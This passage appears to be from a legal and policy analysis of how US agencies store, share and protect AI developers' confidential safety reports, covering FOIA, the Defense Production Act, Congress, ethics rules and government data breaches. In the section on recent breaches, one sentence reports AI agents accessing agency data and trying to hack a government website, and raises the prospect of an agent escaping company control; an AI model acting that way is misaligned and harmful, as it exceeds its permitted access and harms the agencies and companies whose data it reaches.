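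The DPA clause has no such list of permitted recipients, but the lawyers' other reason fits AI reporting well. Companies that must report damaging facts may fear regulators more than competitors. After the Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that the FTC could subpoena companies' own copies of their census reports, some firms gave the Census Bureau worse answers. A developer that expects its safety results to reach FTC investigators may likewise be less frank about its failures.

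#### What authorizes a transfer

The Trade Secrets Act may still require some law to authorize the transfer. One law that might do so is the Paperwork Reduction Act, which lets an agency share information it collected by asking ten or more persons identical questions, unless another law forbids the sharing. A law that bans only public disclosure does not count as forbidding it.

BIS's 2024 proposal might have covered fewer than ten companies. But under White House regulations, a reporting duty in a rule of general application counts as reaching ten people even if it covers fewer. Larkspur's quarterly notices would therefore probably qualify, though its answers to follow-up questions that BIS wrote only for Larkspur might not.

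When the Paperwork Reduction Act does apply, an agency that receives information from another agency must also keep it secret. Under FindLaw's *44 U.S.C. § 3510*, the receiving agency's staff face the same penalties for unlawful disclosure as staff at the agency that collected the information. The act counts the Executive Office of the President as an agency, so the act can also authorize transfers to the White House.

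An agency may be able to share information without relying on the Paperwork Reduction Act. The Justice Department's *Applicability of Trade Secrets Act to Intra-Governmental Exchange of Regulatory Information* (1999) dealt with a housing regulator that wanted to share Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's confidential information with other financial regulators. Only those two companies reported to the regulator, so the Paperwork Reduction Act did not authorize the exchange. The department's lawyers approved it because the regulator's own statute implicitly gave it enough authority. They also noted the department's general presumption that agencies may share information for official purposes unless Congress clearly forbids it.

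Court decisions mostly support this position. In 1979, the Eighth Circuit said it seriously doubted that the Trade Secrets Act restricts transfers between agencies at all. The same year, a Delaware court assumed that the Act applies but found that another statute authorized the transfer. Larkspur should therefore expect little protection from the Act if its report moves from BIS to another agency with a plausible official need for it.

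In March 2025, President Trump also ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records "to the maximum extent consistent with law". The order cannot override a statute that forbids a transfer, but it makes agencies less likely to refuse one when the law is unclear.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows agencies to use threat information that companies share under it only for listed purposes, such as cybersecurity and preventing serious harm. Agencies generally may not use it to regulate a company's lawful activities. These limits would apply if Larkspur reported the water-pump flaw under that law, whereas the DPA clause places no such limits on the use of Larkspur's survey answers.

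### Contractors and outside evaluators

The Trade Secrets Act binds officers and employees of the United States. To be a federal employee, a person must generally be appointed by an official and do government work under an official's supervision. An engineer at a consulting firm usually meets neither condition, even one who spends every day in a federal office reading companies' files.

Congress has extended the Act to particular groups of outsiders. In 1992 it added people acting on behalf of the housing regulator so that, according to a Senate report, the regulator's consultants would face the same criminal penalties as government employees. Congress would not have needed to do this if the Act already covered consultants.

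The gap can produce odd results for AI testing. Suppose a university professor helps CAISI evaluate Larkspur's model. If the professor joins the agency temporarily under the federal law on personnel exchanges with universities, that law treats the professor as an employee under the Trade Secrets Act. If the university does the same work under a contract, the Act probably does not apply to the professor.

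The DPA clause binds contractors, but it would not protect a model that Larkspur volunteered for testing. Read literally, BIS's promise on its survey form would bar BIS from showing an individual company's answers to a consulting firm, because the firm is a "non-government entity".

Agencies fill the gap with nondisclosure agreements. Federal procurement rules have long required contractors that see other companies' secrets while advising the government to agree with those companies to protect the secrets and use them only for the government's work. A good agreement for AI testing would name the people who may see the material and require its return or destruction. It would cover use as well as disclosure, because an evaluator that learned an efficient training method from Larkspur could apply it for another client without telling anyone where it came from.

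Breaching such an agreement does not carry a prison sentence, but the agreement may be more useful than the Trade Secrets Act to a company that wants compensation. Larkspur could sue the contractor for breach if Larkspur was a party to the agreement, and could also bring a claim under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. An agreement between only the agency and the contractor protects Larkspur less, because a court might find that Larkspur has no right to enforce it.

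### Congress

Under 5 U.S.C. 552(d), BIS could not cite a FOIA exemption to keep Larkspur's report from Congress. The Justice Department applies this rule to committees and to each chamber as a whole, but treats a request from a member acting alone much like any other FOIA request. The D.C. Circuit read the rule more broadly in 1979, when it held that the Army had not waived an exemption by giving a document to a single congressman.

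Section 552(d) only prevents agencies from citing FOIA as a reason to withhold information from Congress. The Trade Secrets Act also poses little obstacle, since the attorney general concluded in 1955 that a request from a committee acting within its authority makes a disclosure "authorized by law". The DPA clause is harder to interpret because it does not mention Congress, while the 1953 paragraph expressly exempted it. The 1953 exemption could mean that Congress thought disclosures to it would otherwise be barred.

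A dispute over the old export clause began in 1975, when a House subcommittee subpoenaed companies' reports about the Arab boycott of Israel. Commerce Secretary Rogers Morton refused to provide them, according to JTA's *Confrontation Between Administration and Congress Appears Certain*. He relied on the attorney general's opinion that the law barred disclosure unless the national interest required it. The Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of Attorney General Opinion Advising Secretary of Commerce* (1975) questioned that position. A memo in the Ford Library listed the administration's options, from "Surrender" to "Stonewall it", and described advice to offer the chairman the material in confidence.

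The subcommittee voted to hold Morton in contempt, and in December he handed over the reports on the understanding that the subcommittee would keep them confidential. Congress amended the export law in 1977 to give committees access. The attorney general's 1975 reading is also hard to reconcile with the department's 1981 view that similar words restrict only public disclosure. If BIS refused a committee today, it would have to defend the 1975 reading.

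This argument does not arise under the current export control law, which lets a committee with jurisdiction get license files if its chairman or senior minority member asks. The committee may not disclose confidential material unless the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. Congress can therefore get a developer's license application more easily than the developer's survey answers, but has a clearer duty to keep it secret.

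For other records, secrecy in Congress depends mostly on negotiation and the chambers' own rules. An agency usually marks the documents and asks the committee to keep them confidential, and it may also ask for notice before any release. Staff may have to read the most sensitive pages in a closed room without making copies. In the House, a committee must vote before releasing evidence taken in closed session. The D.C. Circuit has refused to assume that committees will misuse companies' secrets, so a company is unlikely to persuade a judge to stop the transfer.

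#### Why a member can still publish

The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause provides that members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in either chamber. The protection covers legislative acts, including committee work. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the clause protected a senator who had read from the secret Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting and put them in the public record, as well as the aide who helped him.

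If a representative read Larkspur's attack prompts aloud at a hearing, prosecutors could not charge the representative under the DPA clause, and Larkspur could not sue. Only the House could punish the disclosure. Once the prompts were in a public record, BIS could no longer withhold them from the journalist as confidential.

In *Gravel*, the immunity did not cover the senator's arrangement with a private publisher, and in 1979 the Court held that it does not protect press releases and newsletters. Posting the prompts on social media would probably expose a member to a legal risk that disclosing them at a hearing would not.

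### Officials with competing interests

Even a lawful transfer can expose a secret to someone who would profit from it. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that President Trump created in January 2025, made this risk urgent. Trump ordered agencies to give it "full and prompt access" to their unclassified records, as far as the law allowed. Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI, was its public face until he left the government in May 2025.

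In February 2025 unions sued to keep DOGE out of the Labor Department's systems. They alleged that Musk could use DOGE to see the department's investigations of his companies, as well as competitors' trade secrets. Judge John Bates denied an emergency order because the unions had not shown standing to sue. He did not find that Musk or anyone else had looked at a competitor's files.

Critics raised a similar objection when DOGE staff entered the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that month. The bureau holds confidential information about payment companies, and Musk's X had just announced its own payment service. The White House said Musk would excuse himself from any conflict of interest. The critics identified an opportunity for misuse but did not show that X received any competitor's data.

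In the most specific allegation, Daniel Berulis, a technology employee at the National Labor Relations Board, told Congress in April 2025 that DOGE staff had obtained sweeping access to the board's systems and that a large amount of data appeared to have left them. The board's files include companies' proprietary information, and SpaceX, another Musk company, was fighting the board in court at the time. The board denied giving DOGE access and said its own investigation had found no breach.

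In January 2026, in a different case, the Justice Department corrected its earlier statements to a federal court in Maryland. It disclosed that DOGE team members at the Social Security Administration had shared data through an outside server that the agency had not approved. That case concerned personal records, so it does not prove the allegations about business secrets, but it shows that an agency's assurances about who has used its data, and how, can be wrong.

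Ethics law covers people like Musk, who served as a "special government employee", a category for temporary staff. 18 U.S.C. 208 makes it a crime for an official to participate personally and substantially in a particular matter that would affect the official's finances. A contract or an investigation is a particular matter, but a broad policy usually isn't. The official's superior can waive the ban if the financial interest is too small to matter. In 2025 the White House gave such waivers to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising it on AI and cryptocurrency.

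Section 208 restricts which matters officials may work on, and reading a competitor's file without acting on it might not count as participation. A separate ethics regulation forbids employees to use nonpublic information for private gain, but agencies enforce it mainly by disciplining employees. Larkspur could not sue under either rule.

The confidentiality statutes also have a gap here, because an official can misuse information without disclosing it. An official who sent Larkspur's training method to a rival could be prosecuted for disclosing it, but one who left the government and used the method from memory at their own company might never disclose it to anyone. Larkspur could then try suing the former official under trade secret law, which covers wrongful use as well as disclosure. It would first have to find out that the official had read the file, which may be impossible if the agency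 kept no record of who opened it.

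## Breaches of government systems

If a foreign intelligence service broke into BIS's network and copied Larkspur's report, it would not violate the Trade Secrets Act, which does not bind outsiders. The DPA clause does bind them, but a hacker who used the report without publishing it would arguably not have "disclosed" anything.

Neither law would punish an administrator for bad security, such as forgetting to update a server. The administrator would be more likely to lose their job. Nextgov reported in October 2026 that the FBI had removed an Accenture contractor after a missed security patch led to a breach.

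Hacking is a crime under other laws, and Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritize cases in which someone uses AI to break into a computer. But prosecutors can seldom arrest a hacker who works for a foreign government and stays in that country. The secrecy of Larkspur's report would depend mainly on how well BIS and its technology suppliers protect their systems.

### Unpublished earnings at the SEC

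In 2016 thieves made money from files that companies had sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Public companies file reports through the SEC's EDGAR system and can send a test filing first to check that the system will accept the report. Some companies put their real quarterly results in these tests before announcing them.

The SEC (2019) alleged in a complaint that a Ukrainian hacker, Oleksandr Ieremenko, got around EDGAR's login controls, copied test filings and passed them to traders. The traders allegedly made at least $4.1 million by buying and selling shares shortly before at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October 2016.

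The SEC detected the intrusion into its EDGAR filing system in 2016 but did not discover the related trading until August 2017, according to the ABA Banking Journal. It disclosed the intrusion to the public the next month. One SEC commissioner had only just learned of it, according to ThinkAdvisor (2017). The SEC later charged nine defendants. Its *Three Traders Settle Fraud Charges in Edgar Hacking Case* (2020) announced settlements with two traders and a company that one of them controlled.

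An earnings figure is worth stealing only until the company announces it. The start date of Larkspur's training run would lose its value in a similar way. But a rival could use the training method for years, and a saboteur could use the building plans as long as the buildings stand.

### Keys stolen from suppliers

Hackers linked to China broke into systems at the Commerce Department in 2023 and the Treasury in 2024, each time using a digital key that belonged to one of the department's suppliers.

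Commerce's e-mail ran on Microsoft's servers. When someone logs in, Microsoft issues a digital token signed with a secret key, and the mail server accepts any token with a valid signature. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that a group called Storm-0558 obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and had meant to retire in 2021. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for business and government accounts too, so the group could sign its own tokens and read essentially any mailbox on the service. When the board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

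The hackers read the official and personal mailboxes of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department includes BIS. They also downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department, which was the first victim to notice the intrusion. State had paid extra for logs that record access to individual mail items, and its staff had written their own alert for unusual activity.

Commerce had not bought those logs. Microsoft told it about the intrusion on June 23, a week after State had raised the alarm. Microsoft first dated the theft of Commerce's data to June 21, but later found that the hackers had had access since June 6. Commerce wanted to know whether the intrusion had affected its bureaus, but Microsoft could not supply the missing records, so the department never had enough data for a complete assessment. A company that had e-mailed secrets to Commerce that month might not have been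 able to find out whether they were stolen.

Attackers breached the Treasury through a supplier, BeyondTrust, whose software let technicians help employees remotely. The Treasury Department (2024) told a Senate committee that someone had used a stolen BeyondTrust key to reach employees' computers and open unclassified documents. It attributed the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese hackers infiltrated US Treasury Secretary's PC*, which relays a Bloomberg account of a later Treasury report, the hackers reached more than 400 computers and more than 3,000 files. In January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a Chinese hacker it accused of taking part.

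Three US officials told CNN that Chinese hackers had breached the office that reviews foreign investments for national security risks (Lyngaas, *Chinese hackers breached US government office that assesses foreign investments*). Companies give this office confidential details about their owners, technology and security. Section 721 of the DPA expressly exempts their filings from FOIA, so it protects them from records requests better than section 705(d) does, but it did not protect them from hackers with a stolen key. The stolen files included material on the office's investigations, although published accounts do not identify any company whose own filing was taken.

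All these files were unclassified, but officials worried that China could piece them together into useful intelligence. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote in a letter first reported by Semafor that even unclassified information could reveal a great deal about the Treasury's coming actions.

### Security plans for chemical plants

The closest precedent for a file of cluster locations and defenses is the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Under a federal anti-terrorism program, chemical plants used it to report which dangerous chemicals they held, how they stored them, where their security was weak and how they planned to protect the site. They also submitted personal details of workers and visitors so the government could check for terrorist ties. Senator Grassley, citing a CISA notice, put the number of people at 506,191.

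CISA (2024) told the companies in a letter that an intruder had attacked the system between January 23 and 26, 2024. The intruder got in through an Ivanti device used for remote access, installed a web shell (a small program for running commands remotely), and used it several times over two days. Four days before the attack began, CISA had ordered civilian agencies to apply temporary fixes to the same Ivanti product. CISA did not say in the letter whether it had applied them to this device.

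CISA found no sign that the intruder had got beyond the device or copied any data. The agency had encrypted everything in the system and kept the encryption keys out of the intruder's reach. This is the most encouraging of the cases because the intruder probably left without the security plans. However, outsiders have had to rely on CISA's account. Grassley asked for the results of the forensic analysis in July 2024 and later complained that he had not received them.

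The program's legal authority had lapsed in July 2023, six months before the attack, but the system still held information that companies had submitted since 2007. BIS's 2024 survey of AI developers could create the same problem, because the executive order behind it has been revoked but any answers that BIS kept could still be stolen.

### More recent breaches

Hackers have continued to get into federal systems. In August 2025, the federal courts announced extra protection for sensitive case files after escalating attacks on their case management system. These attacks matter to a company that brings a reverse-FOIA suit because it may have to file the disputed pages with the court under seal.

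In mid-2026 hackers breached the Homeland Security Information Network, according to people familiar with the incident (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Hackers breached DHS information-sharing network, people familiar say*). Private companies use this network to exchange sensitive but unclassified information with the government. In August the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives began investigating a "major" incident after a ransomware group claimed responsibility. In November hackers got into an unclassified intelligence system used by the CIA. The attack did not affect classified systems, according to one source (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*).

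The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects banks' confidential reports on suspicious customers, disclosed a breach on November 24, 2026. It took some systems offline and gave affected filers until December 30 to file, according to Constantin (2026), in *FinCEN hack*. The next day, Greig (2026), in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*, reported that investigators had found no evidence that the main database of bank reports was breached. Such early statements can change, as when Microsoft's first date for the Commerce theft turned out to be wrong by 15 days.

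In September 2026, Nextgov reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the SEC and had tried to hack an Education Department website. If developers have to submit secrets to the government, an agent that escaped one company's control could conceivably access a rival's secrets.

### What an agency owes the company

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), the main law on the security of federal computers, requires each agency to protect its information in proportion to the risk of a breach and the harm it would cause. An agency that stored several developers' security plans would therefore need stronger protection than one that stored routine correspondence. CISA can also issue binding directives for civilian agencies to fix particular flaws by a set date.

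An agency must notify Congress within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that a "major incident" has occurred, and must report again as it learns more. Proof of theft is not always necessary. The Treasury Department, for example, counts any intrusion by an "advanced persistent threat", such as a state-sponsored hacking group, as a major incident. Agencies do not always report on time. The Government Accountability Office was expected to find that the Department of Homeland Security had been late in telling Congress about its 2026 breaches, according to *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

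FISMA also led to rules on notifying people whose personal information an agency has lost, but it contains no similar general duty to notify companies about lost trade secrets. CISA did write to the chemical companies, and WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Notification of Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Cybersecurity Intrusion* describes this as following FISMA's reporting requirements. That system, however, held personal data on half a million people. If a thief took only Larkspur's training method, Larkspur might have to rely on a contract, the agency's own policy or an official's discretion to find out.

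A company that learns of a theft quickly can limit the damage. Larkspur could change the guards' schedule within a day and rearrange its network within weeks. CISA's letter to the chemical companies is dated June 20, 2024, almost five months after CISA discovered the intrusion.

#### Why compensation is unlikely

FISMA does not let a company sue over weak security. People whose data the government loses can sometimes sue under the Privacy Act, but companies cannot, because the Act protects only individuals. After hackers took the background-check records of more than 21 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, the D.C. Circuit let victims sue under the Act in 2019, and the government later settled for $63 million.

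The Federal Tort Claims Act helped the drug maker whose secrets the FDA posted online, but it is harder to use after a theft. Deciding how to spend a limited security budget looks like the kind of policy choice for which the government is immune. A company would have a better case if the agency had ignored a binding CISA directive to install a specific fix, because officials have no discretion to disobey such a directive. The company would still have to show that state law makes a private business liable for similar carelessness.

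A takings claim would probably fail because the thief, not the government, took the secret. A contract could help if it required particular security measures that the agency had not used. CISA warned the chemical companies that if they helped notify the people they had submitted for vetting, they would do so "without compensation or opportunity to file a claim". The warning covered only this work, but the companies also had few ways to recover their other losses.

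### What a thief would find in BIS's AI files

Under BIS's 2024 proposal, companies would have sent their quarterly notices to an ordinary e-mail address, ai_reporting@bis.doc.gov. BIS called the data "extremely sensitive" in the Federal Register notice, which appeared less than six months after the Cyber Safety Review Board described how hackers had read the Commerce Secretary's e-mail.

BIS planned to specify later how companies should send their detailed answers, so it might have chosen a safer method for those. But even a short notice would reveal that a particular company planned a very large training run or a new cluster within six months. Encrypting e-mail on its way to BIS would not have stopped an attack like the one in 2023, because the hackers' forged tokens let them pose as the mailbox's legitimate users.

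CCIA, a trade group for computer and internet companies, asked BIS for a more secure way to submit information than e-mail. It also asked BIS to publish its security procedures and collect only the data it needed. Companies would have had to submit a lot of data. BIS estimated that their reports would take a combined 5,000 hours a year, which CCIA thought was far too low.

A thief who broke into BIS could learn and compare the plans of every company that reports, not just those of one developer. The answers about security would show which company protects its model weights least well, and the red-team results would show whose model is best at attacking software. Together with the cluster locations, this information would nearly amount to a list of targets with notes on how to approach each one. It would also be more reliable than rumors or satellite estimates, because lying to a federal agency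 is a crime.

The collection would not include model weights, training data or source code, although BIS wanted to know who held the weights and how they protected them. A thief who wanted to run Larkspur's model would still have to steal the weights from Larkspur. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up two terabytes, while a quarterly report would fit in an e-mail. The new training method is more exposed, because a competent rival could reproduce it from a good enough written description.

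### How likely is another breach?

Giving BIS a copy adds to the risk that Larkspur already runs on its own network. Suppose that thieves have a 10% chance of stealing the report from Larkspur in a given year and a separate 5% chance of stealing it from BIS. The chance that they get it from at least one of them is:

0.10 + 0.05 − (0.10 × 0.05) = 0.145, or 14.5%

The government's copy would add 4.5 percentage points to the risk of theft, or less if Larkspur and BIS relied on the same supplier, because one stolen key might open both systems. The worst case would change more, since a single theft from BIS could expose every developer's information at once.

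These percentages are invented, and past breaches don't provide enough information to estimate real ones. The known cases are those that victims disclosed or reporters found, so there is no count of the systems that hackers attacked without success or entered unnoticed. The systems also varied widely, from a mailbox to an encrypted database, and none of the breaches is known to have exposed AI developers' reports. They do show that capable hackers have wanted this kind of information and have sometimes obtained it, which is enough to justify planning for a breach.

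AI is also changing the odds of a breach, because it can help attackers find software flaws and help defenders fix them. Executive Order 14409, which aims to help defenders use AI, gave CISA 30 days to issue directives that speed up the defense of civilian agencies' systems and to help agencies get AI security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. The same deadline applied to the clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates their repair, while the government's personnel office had 60 days to expand hiring of security specialists. The FinCEN and CIA breaches came to light months after those deadlines. That alone does not mean the measures failed, because directives take time to carry out and nobody outside the government can count the attacks they stopped.

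## Proposals for restricted handling of AI submissions

When BIS proposed regular AI reporting in September 2024, it asked the public how it should collect and store the reports. Trade groups mostly wanted BIS to ask for less information, while research and advocacy groups mostly wanted it to ask for more, and some of the latter explained how to protect what it received. Members of Congress have since introduced bills that would have the government collect even more sensitive material, including model weights, and at least one has no confidentiality clause.

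### Comments on the 2024 proposal

#### Less information, less often

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) urged BIS to adopt "strict data minimization standards" so that companies would hand over only records closely tied to national defense. It also warned that BIS might collect more than it could usefully read. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual rather than quarterly reports, while SIIA and CCIA would have accepted one or two a year.

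Collecting less data would limit what could leak from BIS, and could also reduce the risk inside the company. The Chamber pointed out that each report would need input from the teams that run the computers, build and test the models, and forecast customers' demand. A developer that deliberately keeps those teams' secrets separate would have to combine them in one document.

Under annual reporting, Larkspur's 29-day training run could begin and end between two reports. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, proposed tying the reporting interval to the typical length of large training runs. It also proposed that companies tell BIS promptly, for example within a week, if they unexpectedly decide on a run above the threshold.

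The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology think tank, focused more on which models BIS should cover than on how it should store the reports. It wanted BIS to base its threshold on a model's performance instead of its training compute, and to adjust the duties of open-source projects, which may have no clear owner. A performance threshold might not reduce the amount of information collected, because it could bring in smaller companies with efficient models. Hugging Face (2024), an AI company that hosts openly available models, also posted a comment on the proposal.

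#### More detail

In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) asked for all raw data from red-team tests, including odd results that companies might discard, arguing that averages can hide the worst cases.

Suppose that ten testers each made four of Larkspur's 40 attempts on the water pumps. Overall, 11 attempts succeeded, or 27.5%. If one expert succeeded all four times, the other nine testers succeeded in only 7 of 36 attempts, or about 19%. The model would then be far more dangerous when used by an expert than the average suggests. Chaudhry accepted that companies might be unable to share raw data, but wanted them to share at least the range and distribution of the results in that case. For Larkspur, this fallback looks better than the main proposal because it would reveal the expert's success without giving BIS the prompts.

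Some requests for information would have created new dangers. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) suggested asking developers which security measures from a report by the research organization RAND they had and had not adopted. MIRI wanted details of employees who had recently left, especially those who had known sensitive information. The answers would help BIS judge whether a company can protect a dangerous model, but a spy who obtained them would learn which defenses were missing and which former employees to approach.

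MIRI recognized that the reports would be sensitive but argued that this "should not be used as a reason to allow insufficient reporting or oversight". That argument is persuasive for facts the government would act on, but less so for a full inventory of a company's weaknesses, since the proposed rule gave BIS no power to require companies to fix them.

#### Safer storage

METR proposed end-to-end encryption for the quarterly e-mails. BIS would publish an encryption key, companies would use it to encrypt their messages, and only someone with BIS's matching private key could read them. In a breach like the one at Commerce in 2023, hackers would find only scrambled text if BIS kept its private key outside the breached system. They could still see which companies had written to BIS and when.

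SIIA thought e-mail was the wrong method and pointed to the web portals through which software makers certify their security practices to CISA. It objected to e-mailing an encrypted attachment and then its password, because anyone who breaks into the inbox gets both. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. A portal is easier to use than encryption keys, but it also stores all the submissions in one place, as the chemical plants' system did. SIIA therefore also asked for an isolated environment with controls on access and on copying data out.

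MIRI recommended three levels of secrecy. The highest would cover the location of model weights, cybersecurity details, and "algorithmic secrets", such as a way to make models learn much faster. The middle level would cover test results and methods, which BIS could share with particular agencies or trusted partners but not publish. The lowest would cover general information that posed little risk. Larkspur's training method would belong in the highest level and its red-team results in the middle. MIRI did not specify who would assign the levels or what would happen to an official who ignored them.

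#### More people reporting and reading

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) wanted BIS to share more information. Its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* proposed written criteria for deciding which organizations should receive safety and security information. BIS could also label groups of reports so that a recipient would get those on one issue for a set period. For example, CISA might receive findings about attacks on water systems for 90 days without seeing anyone's training plans. More ambitiously, BIS could become a clearing house that sorts reports before passing them on.

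IAPS, Chaudhry and the nonprofit Palisade Research wanted a way for employees to report concerns directly. Palisade suggested that employees write to the same e-mail address that companies would use for their notices. That seems unwise, because anyone who managed or hacked the inbox could find an employee's complaint beside the employer's report. A separate channel would be safer, and BIS could limit access to staff who do not deal with the companies.

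#### A FOIA exemption by regulation

CCIA and the Chamber asked BIS to make the reports exempt from FOIA, and SIIA asked whether BIS would do so. BIS could not have done this, because only Congress can create a FOIA exemption. A sentence in the rule declaring the reports exempt would at most have repeated the assurance of confidentiality that BIS's regulation already gives.

### Existing models

Congress has written stricter rules for several other kinds of sensitive information.

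| Type of information | Who may see it | Effect on a FOIA request | Limits on government use | Penalty for disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, 6 U.S.C. 673 | Trained government staff and contractors who need it | Exempt | Mainly infrastructure security; no use in civil suits without consent | Up to a year in prison, a fine and loss of a federal job |
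| Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information, 6 U.S.C. 623 | People who need it for chemical security work | Protected from public release | Few; the regulator may use it against the plant | Civil penalties and discipline |
| Safeguards Information, 42 U.S.C. 2167 | People who need it and pass a background check | Exempt | Few; the nuclear regulator may use it | Civil penalties; up to two years in prison for most willful violations |
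| Restricted Data, 42 U.S.C. 2162 and 2274 | People with a clearance who need it | Exempt | Authorized work only | Up to life in prison if the aim is to harm the country |
| Confidential statistics, 44 U.S.C. 3572 | Statistical staff and their sworn agents | Protected if it could identify who supplied it | Statistics only, without consent | Up to five years in prison, a $250,000 fine, or both |

#### Critical infrastructure

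**Protected Critical Infrastructure Information** is information that companies voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security about the security of systems such as power grids and communications networks. A company must request protection when it submits the information. CISA runs the program and checks that each submission qualifies.

This program does not require the information to be commercial. If Larkspur's data center counted as critical infrastructure, the program could protect the guards' schedule, which Exemption 4 covers poorly. But Larkspur would have to submit the schedule voluntarily, since the program does not cover information that the agency compels, such as an answer to a mandatory BIS survey.

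A regulator cannot use the protected copy sent to CISA in a civil suit without the company's consent, but it can use its own powers to demand the same facts from the company. A company therefore cannot hide evidence of a violation by sending it to CISA. The limits on use also have exceptions for criminal cases and for Congress.

#### Chemical plants

**Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information** comes from the program whose system an intruder attacked in 2024. That program required plants to submit their security plans, so it resembles mandatory AI reporting more closely than the voluntary program does.

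The program's authority expired in July 2023, while the government still held the plans. The expiry clause ended the "authority" provided by the law. A plant could argue that the duty to keep its plan secret survived because it is an obligation of the government, not an authority. A requester could answer that the secrecy rules rested on the same expired law. Congress could have avoided this argument by adding one sentence preserving protection for information already submitted, and a new AI reporting law should include one.

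#### Nuclear security and nuclear weapons

**Safeguards Information** is unclassified detail about how nuclear plants and materials are protected against theft and sabotage, such as guards' orders, alarm layouts and response plans. The rules bind anyone who has the information, including plant employees, and bar them from processing it on a computer connected to a network that unauthorized users can reach. This is roughly the isolated storage SIIA wanted from BIS.

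This is probably the best model for the plans of a large AI cluster. It protects a security plan because a saboteur could use it, so nobody has to prove that a guard schedule is "commercial". It is also narrow enough that it would not hide a developer's safety results merely because they were embarrassing.

Restricted Data covers the design of nuclear weapons, the production of the material in them, and some uses of that material to make energy. It is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the writer said he had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case months later, after similar information appeared elsewhere.

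MIRI compared algorithmic secrets to weapons designs. If Congress regulated them the same way, a developer's own engineers might need clearances to work on a training method they had invented. The June 2026 export controls, which cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from two of its models, suggest how disruptive this could be. Such a law would also be hard to apply to ideas that researchers in other countries can discover independently.

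#### Statistics

The confidential statistics law sets the tightest limit on how agencies use information. An agency that collects information under a promise to use it only for statistics cannot use an identifiable answer to regulate, investigate or penalize the company that gave it. The law also treats releasing such an answer under FOIA as a nonstatistical use, which it forbids.

A statistical agency such as the Census Bureau could survey AI developers on these terms and would probably get franker answers than BIS would. It could publish the industry's total computing power if enough companies responded that no single company's figure could be worked out. But the law is poorly suited to catching a dangerous product, because the agency could not send Larkspur's water-pump finding to officials who wanted to restrict the model unless Larkspur agreed.

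#### Controlled unclassified information

A document marked as controlled unclassified information (CUI) has none of these special protections unless another law supplies them. CUI is a government-wide system for marking and handling information that a law, regulation or policy already requires agencies to protect. President Obama created it in 2010 to replace a confusing collection of agency labels. The system sets rules for how staff store and share marked documents, and anyone with a lawful government purpose may generally see those documents.

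The CUI label does not create a FOIA exemption. Under the executive order that established it, marking a document does not affect whether a law requires its disclosure. If BIS marked Larkspur's report "CUI", that might stop an employee from leaving it on a shared drive, but BIS would still need Exemption 3 or 4 to refuse the journalist's request.

### Design options and their costs

#### An express FOIA exemption

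Congress could add a sentence to section 705(d) of the DPA that cites Exemption 3 and requires agencies to withhold information they obtain under section 705. That would settle whether *Kreps* prevents the existing clause from qualifying under that exemption. The sentence should also cover documents in which officials repeat a company's secrets, and it should continue to apply if the DPA lapses.

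A broad exemption would also deny the public access to harmless material. A narrower exemption could list what agencies must withhold, such as training methods, security plans and working attack prompts. It would leave more open to dispute in court, but the public could still obtain headline safety results through FOIA requests. Neither exemption would prevent sharing within government or theft.

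#### Classified storage

An agency must keep a classified record on approved systems and show it only to cleared people who need it. The agency can also store an unclassified report on a classified network. The report would remain subject to FOIA, but a hacker would have to get into a much better defended system.

Either way, fewer people could work on the file, because clearances take time and many of the outside experts who could interpret a red-team test do not have one. Warning a water company would also take longer, because an official would have to approve a version that could leave the secure system. Classified storage makes sense for a combined list of clusters and their defenses, but for routine notices the delays to BIS would probably outweigh the added protection.

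#### Inspection without a copy

Officials could read the most sensitive pages at Larkspur's office and leave without a copy. BIS can already do this under the DPA, since section 705(a) lets the government inspect a company's records and premises as well as demand reports.

Having inspectors read an AI developer's documents without taking copies could keep the documents out of reach of both hackers and FOIA requesters. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a private research group's data were not agency records when the agency that funded the research had a right to obtain them but had never done so. However, an inspector's own notes would normally be agency records, and FOIA also covers files that a contractor keeps for an agency for records management.

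An agency with no copy cannot easily compare Larkspur with other developers or check a detail six months later. Larkspur could also change the document after the visit. To detect that, BIS could keep a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code calculated from its contents. Changing one character would produce a different code, and a thief could not rebuild a building plan from the code alone. The law would still have to require Larkspur to keep the original.

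Inspection works best for material that officials need to understand but rarely need to revisit, such as a network plan. It is poorly suited to emergencies, when BIS might need the details within an hour.

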